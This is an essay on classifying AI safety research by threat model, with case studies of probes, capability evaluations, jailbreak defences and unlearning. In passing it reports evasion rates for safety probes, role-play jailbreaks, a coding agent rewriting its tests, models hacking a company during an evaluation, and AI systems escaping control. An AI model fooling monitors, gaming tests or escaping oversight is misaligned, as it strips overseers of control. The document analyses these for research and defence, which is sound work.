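# Why AI safety research is hard to classify by the threat model it addresses

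## What it takes to count safety research by risk

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing harm. The field is young and loosely defined, and the harms it deals with have little in common. A fraudster may use a chatbot to write convincing messages, an AI agent may pursue a goal nobody gave it, and two trading programs that each work properly may upset a market together. Several groups have tried to measure the field by sorting studies into categories and counting them.

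One reason to count safety research by risk is to check the complaint that researchers have concentrated on a single AI system with the wrong goals and neglected the risks that arise when many AI systems interact, or when AI changes the incentives of whole societies. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls the risks from interacting systems "systematically underappreciated and understudied". It suggests this is because few such systems existed until recently and because even one advanced system presents plenty of unsolved problems. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the focus on single systems to an assumption that artificial general intelligence will arrive as one monolithic system. *Safety's Second Way*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, more bluntly calls this focus a "monolith fixation". Its main example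 is an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Most commentators discussed the incident as a step towards takeover by a single misaligned model, while the post treats it as a failure of coordination among many agents.

Hammond and colleagues cite three overviews of open problems for the claim that most safety work concerns a single system, and the LessWrong post relies on what appears on the front pages of two forums. Neither is a measurement, though the claim may well be right. Checking it requires someone to go through a collection of studies and decide which risk each one is about.

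### The kinds of risk

A threat model is an account of who or what would cause harm, how, and with what result. Four kinds are relevant here.

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with the help of an AI system. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of deepfakes, realistic synthetic images or recordings that a criminal can use for automated phishing.

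Misalignment is harm from an AI system that pursues something its developers did not intend. For example, a coding agent that earns a reward whenever a program passes its tests may learn to rewrite the tests. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the older and broader category of accidents. Their standard example is a self-driving car that crashes because it misunderstands its surroundings, which can happen even if the car has the right goal.

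Structural risk is harm from incentives or from interactions among many actors, and it can arise without any one of them being at fault. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of nuclear deterrence. If better data analysis let one state track another's missile submarines, the second state might fear losing its ability to retaliate and so escalate early in a crisis. Every system would have worked as designed, and the fighting itself might not involve AI. They also offer a rough test, which is that changing one actor's behaviour leaves a structural risk about the same.

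Multi-agent risk is harm from the interaction of several AI systems. Hammond and colleagues divide it into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate although people want them to compete. For example, pricing agents for rival shops would be colluding if they settled on high prices. Some of these hazards are absent when each agent runs alone, as *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out, so tests of single agents will not reveal them.

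Structural and multi-agent risk overlap, but neither includes all of the other. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety tests based on game theory, starts from the observation that well-intentioned, competent agents can together cause a disaster, which fits both definitions. The submarine case is structural but doesn't require interacting AI systems. When one firm runs a chain of agents and the first agent's error spreads to the rest, the risk is multi-agent but not structural, because a single owner could fix it. The research is also partly separate. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists studies of systemic AI risk that leave out interacting agents, and studies of interacting agents that don't cover the effects on society.

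Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) identifies four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) but concentrates on the first two. One agenda proves little about the whole field, but if many groups made the same choice, a good count should show more work on misuse and misalignment than on the other two.

### From a pile of papers to a percentage

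Conference proceedings are the easiest collection to work with. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a tracker announced on LessWrong, covers all 55,794 papers at three large machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used 69,290 main-track papers from ten conferences. Such lists are nearly complete, and the papers have passed peer review. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, left out preprints, which authors post online before review, partly because the same work would often appear twice.

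Counting conference papers misses work that is never presented at a conference. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) observed in *AI safety* that a good deal of interesting work appeared only in preprints, blog posts and the comments beneath them, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early safety organisation, had decided to keep most of its work private for security reasons. The LessWrong tracker has only nine papers on control, meaning methods that limit the damage an untrustworthy model can do. Perhaps hardly anyone works on control, or perhaps the people who do publish elsewhere, and we cannot tell which from conference data. The same problem complicates the neglect debate, because a conference count of work on multi-agent risk misses Hammond and colleagues' report, which came out as a technical report of the Cooperative AI Foundation.

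A count could also use papers published by AI companies. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists multi-agent safety among three areas with few or no papers. Its authors warn that companies may withhold some research for good reasons, such as keeping attackers from learning about defences. They therefore also looked at the companies' incentives, and did not expect the incentive to work on multi-agent safety to grow much.

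The next choice is what to count. Papers are easy to count, but a short note and a two-year project each count as one. Counting people gets closer to measuring effort, but the counter has to decide how to count an engineer who spends one day a week on safety. Money shows priorities most directly, but funders often give it to organisations, which can work on several risks at once. For *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, one person looked briefly at the websites of the 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended for funding, then sorted the organisations by cause area. AI was a single cause area, so the result cannot separate misuse from misalignment.

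Grants for single projects are easier to classify by risk. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists monitors for scheming agents (agents that deceive their overseers), biosecurity testing, and oversight for networks of agents. Some projects still fit more than one category. CIFAR (2026), a Canadian research organisation, announced a project by the computer scientist Zhijing Jin that applies game theory to misaligned behaviour in settings where several agents collaborate. Someone counting by risk could put that money under either misalignment or multi-agent risk.

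The codebook, the written definitions and tie-breaking rules that coders follow, probably matters more than any other step. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University publishes an unusually full one. Safety must be an article's main subject, and coders leave the article out if its argument or its relevance to AI is unclear. Side effects count only when they follow directly from the actions of a deployed system. For example, ETO excludes an article on how large-scale AI deployment might eventually destabilise certain types of government, which is a clear example of a structural risk. A count under these rules will include little structural work, however much of it exists, and policy research is also less likely to qualify. ETO tells readers to treat its numbers as estimates.

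Other researchers define the field differently. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, CSET, the Georgetown centre behind ETO, grouped publications by their citation links and picked out the clusters on robustness, interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and reward learning. It stated that these three areas do not cover the whole field. Silva's definition covers misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems. It is deliberately narrower than the one in the *International AI Safety Report*, which has a separate heading for systemic risks. Most of these schemes also sort papers by topic or technique, so anyone who wants totals by threat model must first match those labels to threat models.

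The coder may be a person, a search query or a language model. Juric and colleagues tuned their queries until about 90 per cent of sampled results were relevant, and acknowledged that they had not read all the papers. That figure shows how many of the results were irrelevant, but not how many relevant papers the queries missed. The team also had to drop some topics, including verifiability, because no query worked well enough.

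Roytburg and Miller searched for papers using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to judge the matches. The safety list includes "AI arms race" and "multipolar dynamics" but neither "multi-agent" nor "collusion", so a paper on colluding agents that contained none of the listed terms never reached the model. Silva avoided keywords because "alignment" can also mean lining up two images. Instead, a language model screened every paper and kept the doubtful ones, and a second pass removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a minor topic. Both passes used only titles and abstracts, where authors tend to mention the risk they want to advertise.

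The final count needs a denominator and a rule for studies that concern more than one risk. The LessWrong tracker lists 45 papers under multi-agent safety, which is 1.9 per cent of its safety papers, or 0.08 per cent of all the papers it covers. Silva reports shares of all accepted papers to separate growth in safety research from growth in the conferences. The share of safety papers seems more natural for judging whether a risk is neglected, but any doubt about what counts as safety research also applies to that figure.

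### Agreement between coders

Careful coders still disagree, so researchers usually have two of them label the same sample and report how often they match. Raw agreement overstates their consistency, because two people who labelled at random would match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each coder uses each label.

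Suppose two coders read 100 abstracts and mark those that concern misalignment. Each marks 50. They both mark 45 of the same abstracts and both leave another 45 unmarked, so observed agreement is 0.90. If they had marked abstracts at random at the same rates, they would both have marked a given abstract with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and both left it unmarked with the same probability. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

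Now the same two coders look for multi-agent risk, which is rarer. Each marks 10 of the 100 abstracts, and they agree on 5 of these. Observed agreement is still 0.90. But because each coder says no 90% of the time, their expected agreement by chance is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

| Label | Both yes | Only one says yes | Both no | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
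|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment (common) | 45 | 10 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Multi-agent risk (rare) | 5 | 10 | 85 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most items, if one label dominates. Statisticians call this a paradox, and it occurred twice in Silva's study. Two language models agreed on 85 per cent of papers when judging whether safety or ethics was central enough to keep a paper in the study, and on 96 per cent when judging whether an abstract described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety or of ethics. Kappa was 0.46 both times, which implies chance agreement of about 72 per cent in the first case and 93 per cent in the second. Silva therefore also reports Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and remains stable in such cases. It was 0.79 for the first judgement and 0.95 for the second.

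The low kappa is still useful to anyone who counts a rare category. In the invented example, the coders agreed on only five of the 15 papers that at least one of them labeled multi-agent. Both would still report ten multi-agent papers per hundred, and a reader might take the matching totals as confirmation.

Kappa and AC1 measure reliability, which is whether coders agree. Validity is whether a category captures what the researcher wants to measure, and coders can agree almost perfectly on a category that lacks it. Roytburg and Miller's two annotators, who checked a sample of the filter's decisions, reached a kappa of 0.925. Silva later matched 4,317 papers from their data set against the new labels. Of the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety, only 27.3 per cent met Silva's definition of safety. Another 31.0 per cent fell under reliability and explainability, and 32.1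 per cent under general machine learning.

Silva's labels were also consistent, with a kappa of 0.85 between two language models on the same set of classes. Roytburg and Miller's definition of safety includes the robustness of ordinary models, while Silva's mostly excludes it. Silva's definition probably suits someone worried about highly capable systems, and the broader one suits someone who wants to know whether everyday systems work as intended.

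Safety research is hard to count by threat model for several reasons. The categories overlap; for example, one expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, described multi-agent risks as more a catalyst of other risks than a risk of their own. A single method, such as monitoring what a model does, can guard against both malicious users and misaligned models. When a study concerns several risks, the counter has to choose how much it adds to each total. Much of the work on structural risk is governance research, which some codebooks do not count as safety research. Authors' own labels change over the years and may not match the harm their work would prevent. Counting the humans and AI systems in a study is easier than judging its threat model, but their number does not determine what kind of harm is at issue.

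## Whether misuse, misalignment and structural risk are separate categories

A pie chart of safety research by threat model makes sense only if each harm belongs to a single category. The categories in the best-known lists of AI risks overlap, and several of the lists say so. They were written for other purposes, such as advising governments or choosing safeguards, where some overlap causes few problems.

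### Four ways to divide the risks

By 2019, people who wrote about AI risk commonly divided it into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that did something unexpected. The usual remedies then target one person, by denying a criminal access or getting an engineer to take more care. They proposed a structural perspective to cover the earlier steps. Their example is the European railways before the First World War, which ran as designed and were not misused. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which on one reading of the war's origins helped to start and widen it.

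In their account, AI can change the incentives that people face, as in the submarine example, and existing incentives can also change how people build and use AI. These existing incentives can contribute to harms that look at first like plain accidents or misuse. From the start, then, structure was a further question to ask about any harm, including one already labelled an accident or misuse.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* groups its four areas of risk by what would prevent them:

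- **Misuse:** a user deliberately gets the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. The developer needs to keep dangerous capabilities away from that user.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. The developer needs better oversight of the model and ways to contain it.
- **Mistakes:** the system does not know that it is causing harm. An agent running a power grid might overload a line because it was unaware that the line needed maintenance. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, deals with much of this.
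- **Structural risks:** changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm. The remedy is often a new norm or institution.

The paper states that its risk areas are "not a categorization", because they overlap and do not cover everything. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company. The paper recommends safeguards against both misuse and misalignment in such cases. Developers can follow this advice, but it doesn't help someone who must assign each piece of research to a single category. The line between misalignment and mistakes is also blurry, because the paper counts a model as "knowingly" causing harm even when it acts on a bias it has learned as a sort of instinct, or when training has convinced it that a harmful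 act is good.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts for policymakers, divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both everyday unreliability and loss of control, so they cover most of what Google DeepMind splits into mistakes and misalignment. The report also says that its groups can overlap and don't cover every risk. For instance, its section on manipulation is in the chapter on malicious use but mentions harms that nobody intends, such as dependence on AI.

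Systemic risk is not the same as structural risk. The report defines systemic risks as those that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy, and discusses two of them, disruption of labour markets and loss of human autonomy. The risk that a race between two laboratories ends in disaster before either has deployed anything widely is structural but not systemic in this sense. The report adds in a footnote that the EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" for large-scale harm from general-purpose models. A paper on AI-assisted bioweapons could therefore be about systemic risk in the Act's terms and misuse in the report's. A structural category built by searching for "systemic risk" would mix papers that use the term in these two senses.

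*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a project led from MIT, collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists and coded them by cause. Each risk gets exactly one answer to each of three questions: whether the harm is caused by a human, an AI system or "other", whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. AI systems were the cause in 42 per cent of the 1,480 risks that could be coded, and humans in 38 per cent. The remaining fifth went under "other", which mixes harms that humans and AI systems produce together with harms whose cause the original list left unclear. Intentional and unintentional harms each made up 35 per cent. These figures describe how writers attribute risks, not how often the harms occur.

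In this scheme, misuse corresponds roughly to intentional harm by a human, and misalignment to intentional harm by an AI system. Structural risk has no combination of its own. A coder would class an arms race between governments as human-caused, like fraud, and then have to decide whether its result was intentional. A second taxonomy in the same work sorts risks by subject and lets a risk belong to more than one. It has separate entries for competitive dynamics, AI systems that pursue their own goals, and multi-agent risks, so structural risk is spread over several entries. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that dividing causes between humans and AI is a simplification, and they have not tested whether coders outside their team would classify new risks the same way.

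### A crash, a dictator and a race

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use a fatal crash to argue that incentives can lead to what looks like an accident. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, the car detected the woman early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off because oversensitive braking might make the car look worse than its competitors. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

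The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found a more complicated set of causes. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, so the critics of the vision system were partly right. Uber had also deactivated the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car, without fully replacing it. Uber's stated reason, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018), was to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior". An engineer could want that without thinking about competitors, though a jerky ride would also have made a poor impression on the chief executive.

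The NTSB named one probable cause, that the operator in the driver's seat had been looking at her phone. It listed several contributing factors: Uber's poor safety culture, the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

That last finding complicates the idea of structural risk. Google DeepMind defines a structural harm as one that a change in a single person's behaviour would not have prevented. The Tempe crash does not meet that definition, yet it is Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of structural risk. The definition and the example can be reconciled because Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test concerns the level of risk rather than a single event. An attentive operator might have saved the woman that night, but the company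 would still have had the same pressures and poor supervision, and another operator could have looked away on another night. The NTSB's recommendations seem to reflect similar reasoning. Five of the six went to federal and state regulators and an association of motor-vehicle administrators, and the sixth asked Uber to finish building a safety management system.

So coders using the same investigation could classify the crash as human error, based on its probable cause, or as something close to structural risk, based on the recommended remedies.

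Suppose someone tries to become dictator with the help of a powerful AI system, and the system escapes their control. Under Google DeepMind's definitions, how this case is classified depends on whether that person is the system's developer. If they are a customer of an AI company, their harmful instructions are misuse and the escape is misalignment. If they run the company, their instructions don't go against the developer's intent, so the case involves only misalignment. If the system obeys them instead of escaping, and they are its developer, neither definition fits, although most people would call that misuse. Research on how to stop the head of an AI company from seizing power would then have no obvious category.

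Misuse and misalignment are also closely connected in this case, because the dictator might have succeeded if the developers had solved alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think techniques without this drawback are possible in principle. If they are right, one study can reduce misalignment risk and add to misuse risk, but a count of studies by threat model would record only the reduction in misalignment risk.

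For the last case, suppose two companies are racing, and one cuts its testing short and releases a misaligned model that causes harm. This counts as misalignment because a change to one system, aligning the model, would have prevented the harm. But if the company had held back, its rival might have released something just as bad. As in Tempe, the event looks like a different kind of risk from the situation that led to it.

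In a slower version, firms gradually hand control to increasingly capable AI systems because they could not otherwise compete. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work, treats this as separate from accidents and misuse, since every firm may be competent and well-meaning. The post also describes it as a failure of alignment. Misalignment and accident are therefore not interchangeable labels, and anyone who converts one classification scheme into the other by swapping the labels will misclassify cases like this one.

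The table applies each scheme's definitions to the three cases. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discussed the crash themselves; the other entries are inferences from the definitions.

| Case | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Slattery and colleagues (cause and intent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled brake | Accident with structural causes | Mistake | Malfunction | Human, AI or other; unintentional |
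| Would-be dictator loses control | Misuse and accident | Misalignment; also misuse if someone else developed the system | Misuse and malfunction | AI or other; intent depends on whose goal counts |
| Race leads to release of a misaligned model | Accident with structural causes | Misalignment, structural risk or both | Malfunction | Human, AI or other; intent depends on what the company expected |

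### The dispute over "accident" and "misuse"

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) argued that most existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad, is structural, like climate change. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly because others will bear much of the harm, which he considers normal for any unregulated technology with large side effects. He thinks calling the resulting disaster an accident would absolve people who should have known better, while calling it misuse would suggest that someone intended it, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. In his view, most people are just somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit. Krueger later clarified that he objected mainly to treating accident and misuse as the only two options,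 and less to the words themselves.

Some replies discussed what "accident" means. The commenter johnswentworth associated the word with obvious risks that nobody had mitigated. Rohin Shah, later first author of Google DeepMind's paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives will push developers to be less careful.

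The connotations of "accident" can affect how coders classify research. If one coder takes the word to mean that nobody wanted the outcome, and another takes it to mean that nobody could have foreseen it, they will disagree about reckless releases, where the harm was unwanted but foreseeable. A codebook that uses the word has to define it.

Other commenters defended the distinction itself. Steven Byrnes wanted to separate disasters that the people who switched the system on wanted from disasters they didn't. He said newcomers tend to assume that talk of AI catastrophe is about the first kind, even after he has told them many times that he means the second. Rob Bensinger based the distinction on whether the developers intended the bad outcome. He allowed that the words might be poor but thought the concepts were very natural. He classed mixed cases, such as someone trying to seize power but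 failing to solve alignment, as accidents, because the person's aims make no difference once they can't achieve them, and events unfold much as they would in any other accident.

Bensinger's rule would be easy to apply, and it gives a definite answer where the published schemes often do not. It works best for predicting how a disaster would unfold. It is less suited to prevention, because keeping the would-be dictator away from the system would have averted the disaster as surely as better alignment would. Research on restricting access is therefore relevant to that case, even though the case counts as an accident under the rule.

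Krueger's own answer was to ask Bensinger what "intended" meant. Had the developers sought the outcome, or merely known that it was likely to follow? A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists the grades that lawyers distinguish here:

- intent;
- oblique intent, where a person knows that a side effect will follow;
- recklessness, where they know that it might;
- negligence, where they should have known that it might;
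- accident, where nobody could have expected them to know.

People who divide harms into intended and unintended draw the line at different points on this scale. Krueger wrote that a known side effect is not an accident. Slattery and colleagues count a harm as intentional if it was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, which appears to include oblique intent. If "intended" means only that the developers sought the outcome, harms involving oblique intent are unintended. A company that knows its product will put people out of work, and regrets it, has caused an intentional harm under Slattery and colleagues' definition and an unintentional one under the narrower definition. Most of the behaviour that Krueger expects from AI companies falls between the two ends of the scale, so moving the line would change the classification of many cases.

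Byrnes came to agree with Krueger that accident and misuse make a poor pair of categories for existential risk. He imagined a war in which both sides use advanced AI and humanity dies in the crossfire. Each system did what its side's generals asked, so nothing had malfunctioned, but he did not want to say that either side had necessarily misused AI. He still thought there was a "pretty solid" line between systems that do what their designers specifically intended and systems that do things their designers never wanted. Krueger doubted even this, since the designers in the war example had not intended human extinction. Byrnes replied that such examples were edge cases, and that an AI system that seeks power and kills everyone is clearly on the unintended side.

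Byrnes seems right that his line is clear in the cases he cares about most, but that does not make it a full set of categories. Structural risk does not fit neatly on either side, because the war counts as intended if one looks at the orders and unintended if one looks at the result. A count based on the developers' intent could therefore be quite reliable without measuring how much research deals with incentives.

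Krueger claims that most existential risk is structural, but *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which he recommended as a primer, argues that if structure is a perspective, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk is structural, because one can look at any risk that way. It suggests asking instead how important structural causes are to a given risk, or how far a change in incentives would reduce it. Krueger's claim can be reworded to say that incentives play a large part in most of the ways AI might cause extinction. That is plausible, and it is compatible with most of the same risk also being misalignment.

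The post's main author, who wrote it with Jess Whittlestone, went further in a later comment. Replying to an objection to the post's description of the Uber crash as an accident, the author agreed that the description was too strong and said that the whole scheme now seemed to add needless abstraction. Things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often because of a complicated mixture of all three. One could call a failure misuse if it was mostly malice, an accident if mostly incompetence, and structural if mostly incentives, but the author found it unclear what "mostly" would mean.

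### Kinds of event or contributing causes

Some cases are hard to classify only if misuse, misalignment and structural risk are kinds of event, so that each disaster must be exactly one of them. If they are contributing causes, one disaster can have several. For example, developers in a race might release a model early, and the model might have the wrong goals, with both needed for the harm to occur. Misuse can have structural causes too. The *Clarifications* post gives the example of researchers whose need to publish spreads powerful language models, which other people then use to produce misinformation. The two readings agree when only one of these causes is present, as when a fraudster misuses a chatbot that works properly.

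The event reading gives shares that add up to 100 per cent, but it needs a rule for deciding which cause determines a harm's category. If the rule picks the last step before the harm, structural risk will nearly always have a small share, because that step is almost always something a person or a system does. A rule that picks the earliest important incentive would make the share large, because few companies build AI without competitors in mind. Neither result would show what researchers are working on, so a critic who finds that structural risk has a small share should check the rule before concluding that the field neglects it.

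On the causal reading, a coder marks every cause that applies, so a study can count as concerning both misalignment and incentives, which the event reading doesn't allow. The shares then add up to more than 100 per cent, so they don't show how the field divides its effort. But if some incentive lies behind nearly every harm, a coder could mark nearly every study as structural. Coders would then have to decide how much a cause must matter before it counts, which is the same problem they had with "mostly".

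Coders can limit that problem by classifying each study by the cause it addresses. For example, the Tempe crash could prompt three studies. One improves how cars recognise pedestrians, another tests ways to keep operators attentive, and a third compares state rules for testing self-driving cars. All three concern the same harm, but each addresses a different cause. A coder could classify them without deciding what kind of event the crash was. The third would count as work on structural causes, but the first would not, even though competition may have contributed to the crash.

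This approach resembles Google DeepMind's grouping of risks by their remedies, and it probably suits a count of research better than any scheme that sorts the harms themselves. It also makes the claim of neglect easier to test, because one can count the studies that try to change incentives or how actors interact. It works less well for studies that measure a danger without proposing a remedy, and for methods that act on several causes at once.

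## Methods that serve several threat models at once

To classify a study by the risk it addresses, coders have to agree on what "address" means. It can refer to the risk that motivated the researchers, the risk associated with the failure they tested, or a risk that other people could use the result against, even if the researchers never considered it. If a codebook only asks which risk a study addresses, each coder has to choose one of these meanings.

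*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang et al., 2025) presents a way to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained language model. Three coders could classify it differently without any of them being wrong. The abstract mentions both misuse and misalignment, so a coder who goes by motive would mark both. The experiments test whether someone can restore the knowledge by training the model further, which is mostly something a malicious person would do, so a coder who goes by the test would mark only misuse. A coder who goes by use could add structural risk, because a regulator might one day require every company to remove such knowledge so that none gains by skipping the step.

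Possible uses are the hardest to limit, because one can imagine almost any safety result helping against almost any risk. A codebook that counts possible uses needs a restriction, such as including only those already proposed in print.

### Interpretability

An activation probe is a simple tool for reading a language model's inner workings. As the model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether, say, the user wants help with a cyberattack. The model computes its activations anyway, so running a probe takes very little extra computation. Having a second language model read every request could double the computation.

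*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests probes on requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Simple probes failed when a short harmful request sat inside a very long prompt. One that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99 per cent of these attacks, presumably because the surrounding code outweighed the request in the average. The team's preferred probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, and it missed only 3 per cent. Passing the least certain 8 per cent of cases to a language model produced fewer errors than using the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. Google now uses such probes in Gemini, but they are still fairly easy to fool on purpose. When another model rewrote attacks as stories, the preferred probe missed 42 per cent of them.

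Kramár and colleagues wanted to stop malicious users and tested the probes on malicious requests, which suggests that their work addresses misuse. But they also cite earlier work in which probes detected deceptive intent in a model, so the same kind of tool could help against misalignment.

Probes could address structural risk if they helped rivals check each other's claims. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), trusted international agreements will probably depend on technical procedures that certify claims about AI systems or the computers behind them. A company might use a probe to show foreign inspectors that it blocks requests for cyberattacks. This is speculative, since the inspectors would need to know that the company really ran the model and probe it had shown them. Inspections can also reveal too much. In the same paper's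 example, inspectors visit a data centre to check its computing power and learn about its security systems in the process.

### Dangerous-capability evaluation

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could do something harmful, such as help build a weapon. Kramár and colleagues quote two results that companies published in 2025. Anthropic had set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In its Claude 4 system card, the company reported that it could not rule out needing the stricter safeguards attached to that threshold. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think generated detailed technical knowledge in these fields and gave real help with some stages of some routes to harm.

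Anthropic's threshold is about what people could do with the model, so the motive for the evaluation is concern about misuse. But the evaluation measures an ability, which is not in itself a failure. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* describes evaluations as arguably not safety work in themselves, though a useful input to it. A misaligned system with the same knowledge could also use it, so the result helps estimate how much damage misalignment could do, but not how likely misalignment is.

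Capability evaluations have a clearer structural use than probes do. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, states that their purpose is to keep AI companies and regulators informed about which security measures they already need, and that regulation is impossible without these evaluations. If every company had to meet the same threshold, a company that held back a dangerous model would have less reason to fear that a competitor would release something similar. The two results from 2025 don't provide that reassurance, because each company applied its own framework to its own model.

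### Defence against jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, for instance by presenting the request as part of a role-play. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* that jailbreaks resemble sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion. In both cases the model responds well to the plain question, but an irrelevant addition to the prompt changes its response. They therefore tried to train models to ignore such additions.

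They compared two ways of doing this. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), they first recorded the model's answer to the plain prompt. They then added a jailbreak or a wrong opinion to the prompt and trained the model to give the recorded answer anyway. In activation consistency training (ACT), they trained the model's activations on the altered prompt to match those on the plain one, by minimising

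loss = average of ‖h(altered prompt) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²

Here h denotes the activations of the model being trained, and h₀ those of the original model. The average covers all layers and the final tokens that both prompts share.

BCT cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8 to 2.9 per cent on one test. An average of 5.7 per cent of jailbreaks across two tests still worked after BCT, compared with 38.1 per cent after ACT. BCT also made the model more reluctant to answer harmless requests that looked harmful. It answered 75.5 per cent of them, compared with 88.3 per cent after ACT. The two methods did about equally well on sycophancy, so a developer who had compared them only on sycophancy would have had no reason to expect such a large difference on jailbreaks.

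Irpan and colleagues present consistency training as work on alignment problems. Their tests cover misuse, since the jailbreaks were attempts to get help with harmful requests, and arguably misalignment, since developers don't want a model that flatters its users. The connection to structural risk is weak. Consistency training spares a company from writing new example answers each time it changes its rules, and cheaper safety measures are easier to keep up under competition, but by that reasoning any method that saves money would count as structural work.

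### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove specific knowledge or skills from a model without the expense of retraining it from scratch. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) cites recent evaluations which found that existing methods often hide knowledge instead of erasing it, so that even harmless further training can bring it back.

Sondej and colleagues tried to make the removal last. Their method repeats four steps:

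1. Make a copy of the model and train it on the dangerous material. They suspect that this reactivates knowledge that earlier unlearning had only made dormant.
2. Use the copy to work out how to change each of the model's weights so as to damage that knowledge.
3. Scale these changes to a constant overall strength.
4. Discard any change that would hurt the model's performance on other material, and apply the rest to the original model. If g_u is the proposed change to a weight and g_r is the change that would improve the rest of the model's performance, the method keeps g_u only when the two have the same sign.

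They tested this on three small models, the largest with about a billion parameters. They first removed the ability to write Python, which is harmless but easy to measure, and then knowledge of biology that might help someone make a weapon. For the second test they used 1,273 multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After each removal they retrained the model on the same kind of material to see how much it relearned. Their method did 40 per cent better than the leading earlier one. They acknowledge that they did not try other ways of recovering the knowledge, such as jailbreaks.

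Their misalignment concern is that models may learn about the safeguards developers use to control them and later get around those safeguards. None of the experiments removed knowledge about safeguards. A coder who marked the paper as misalignment work would be relying on the introduction and on the reasonable guess that a method that removes biology knowledge would also remove knowledge about safeguards.

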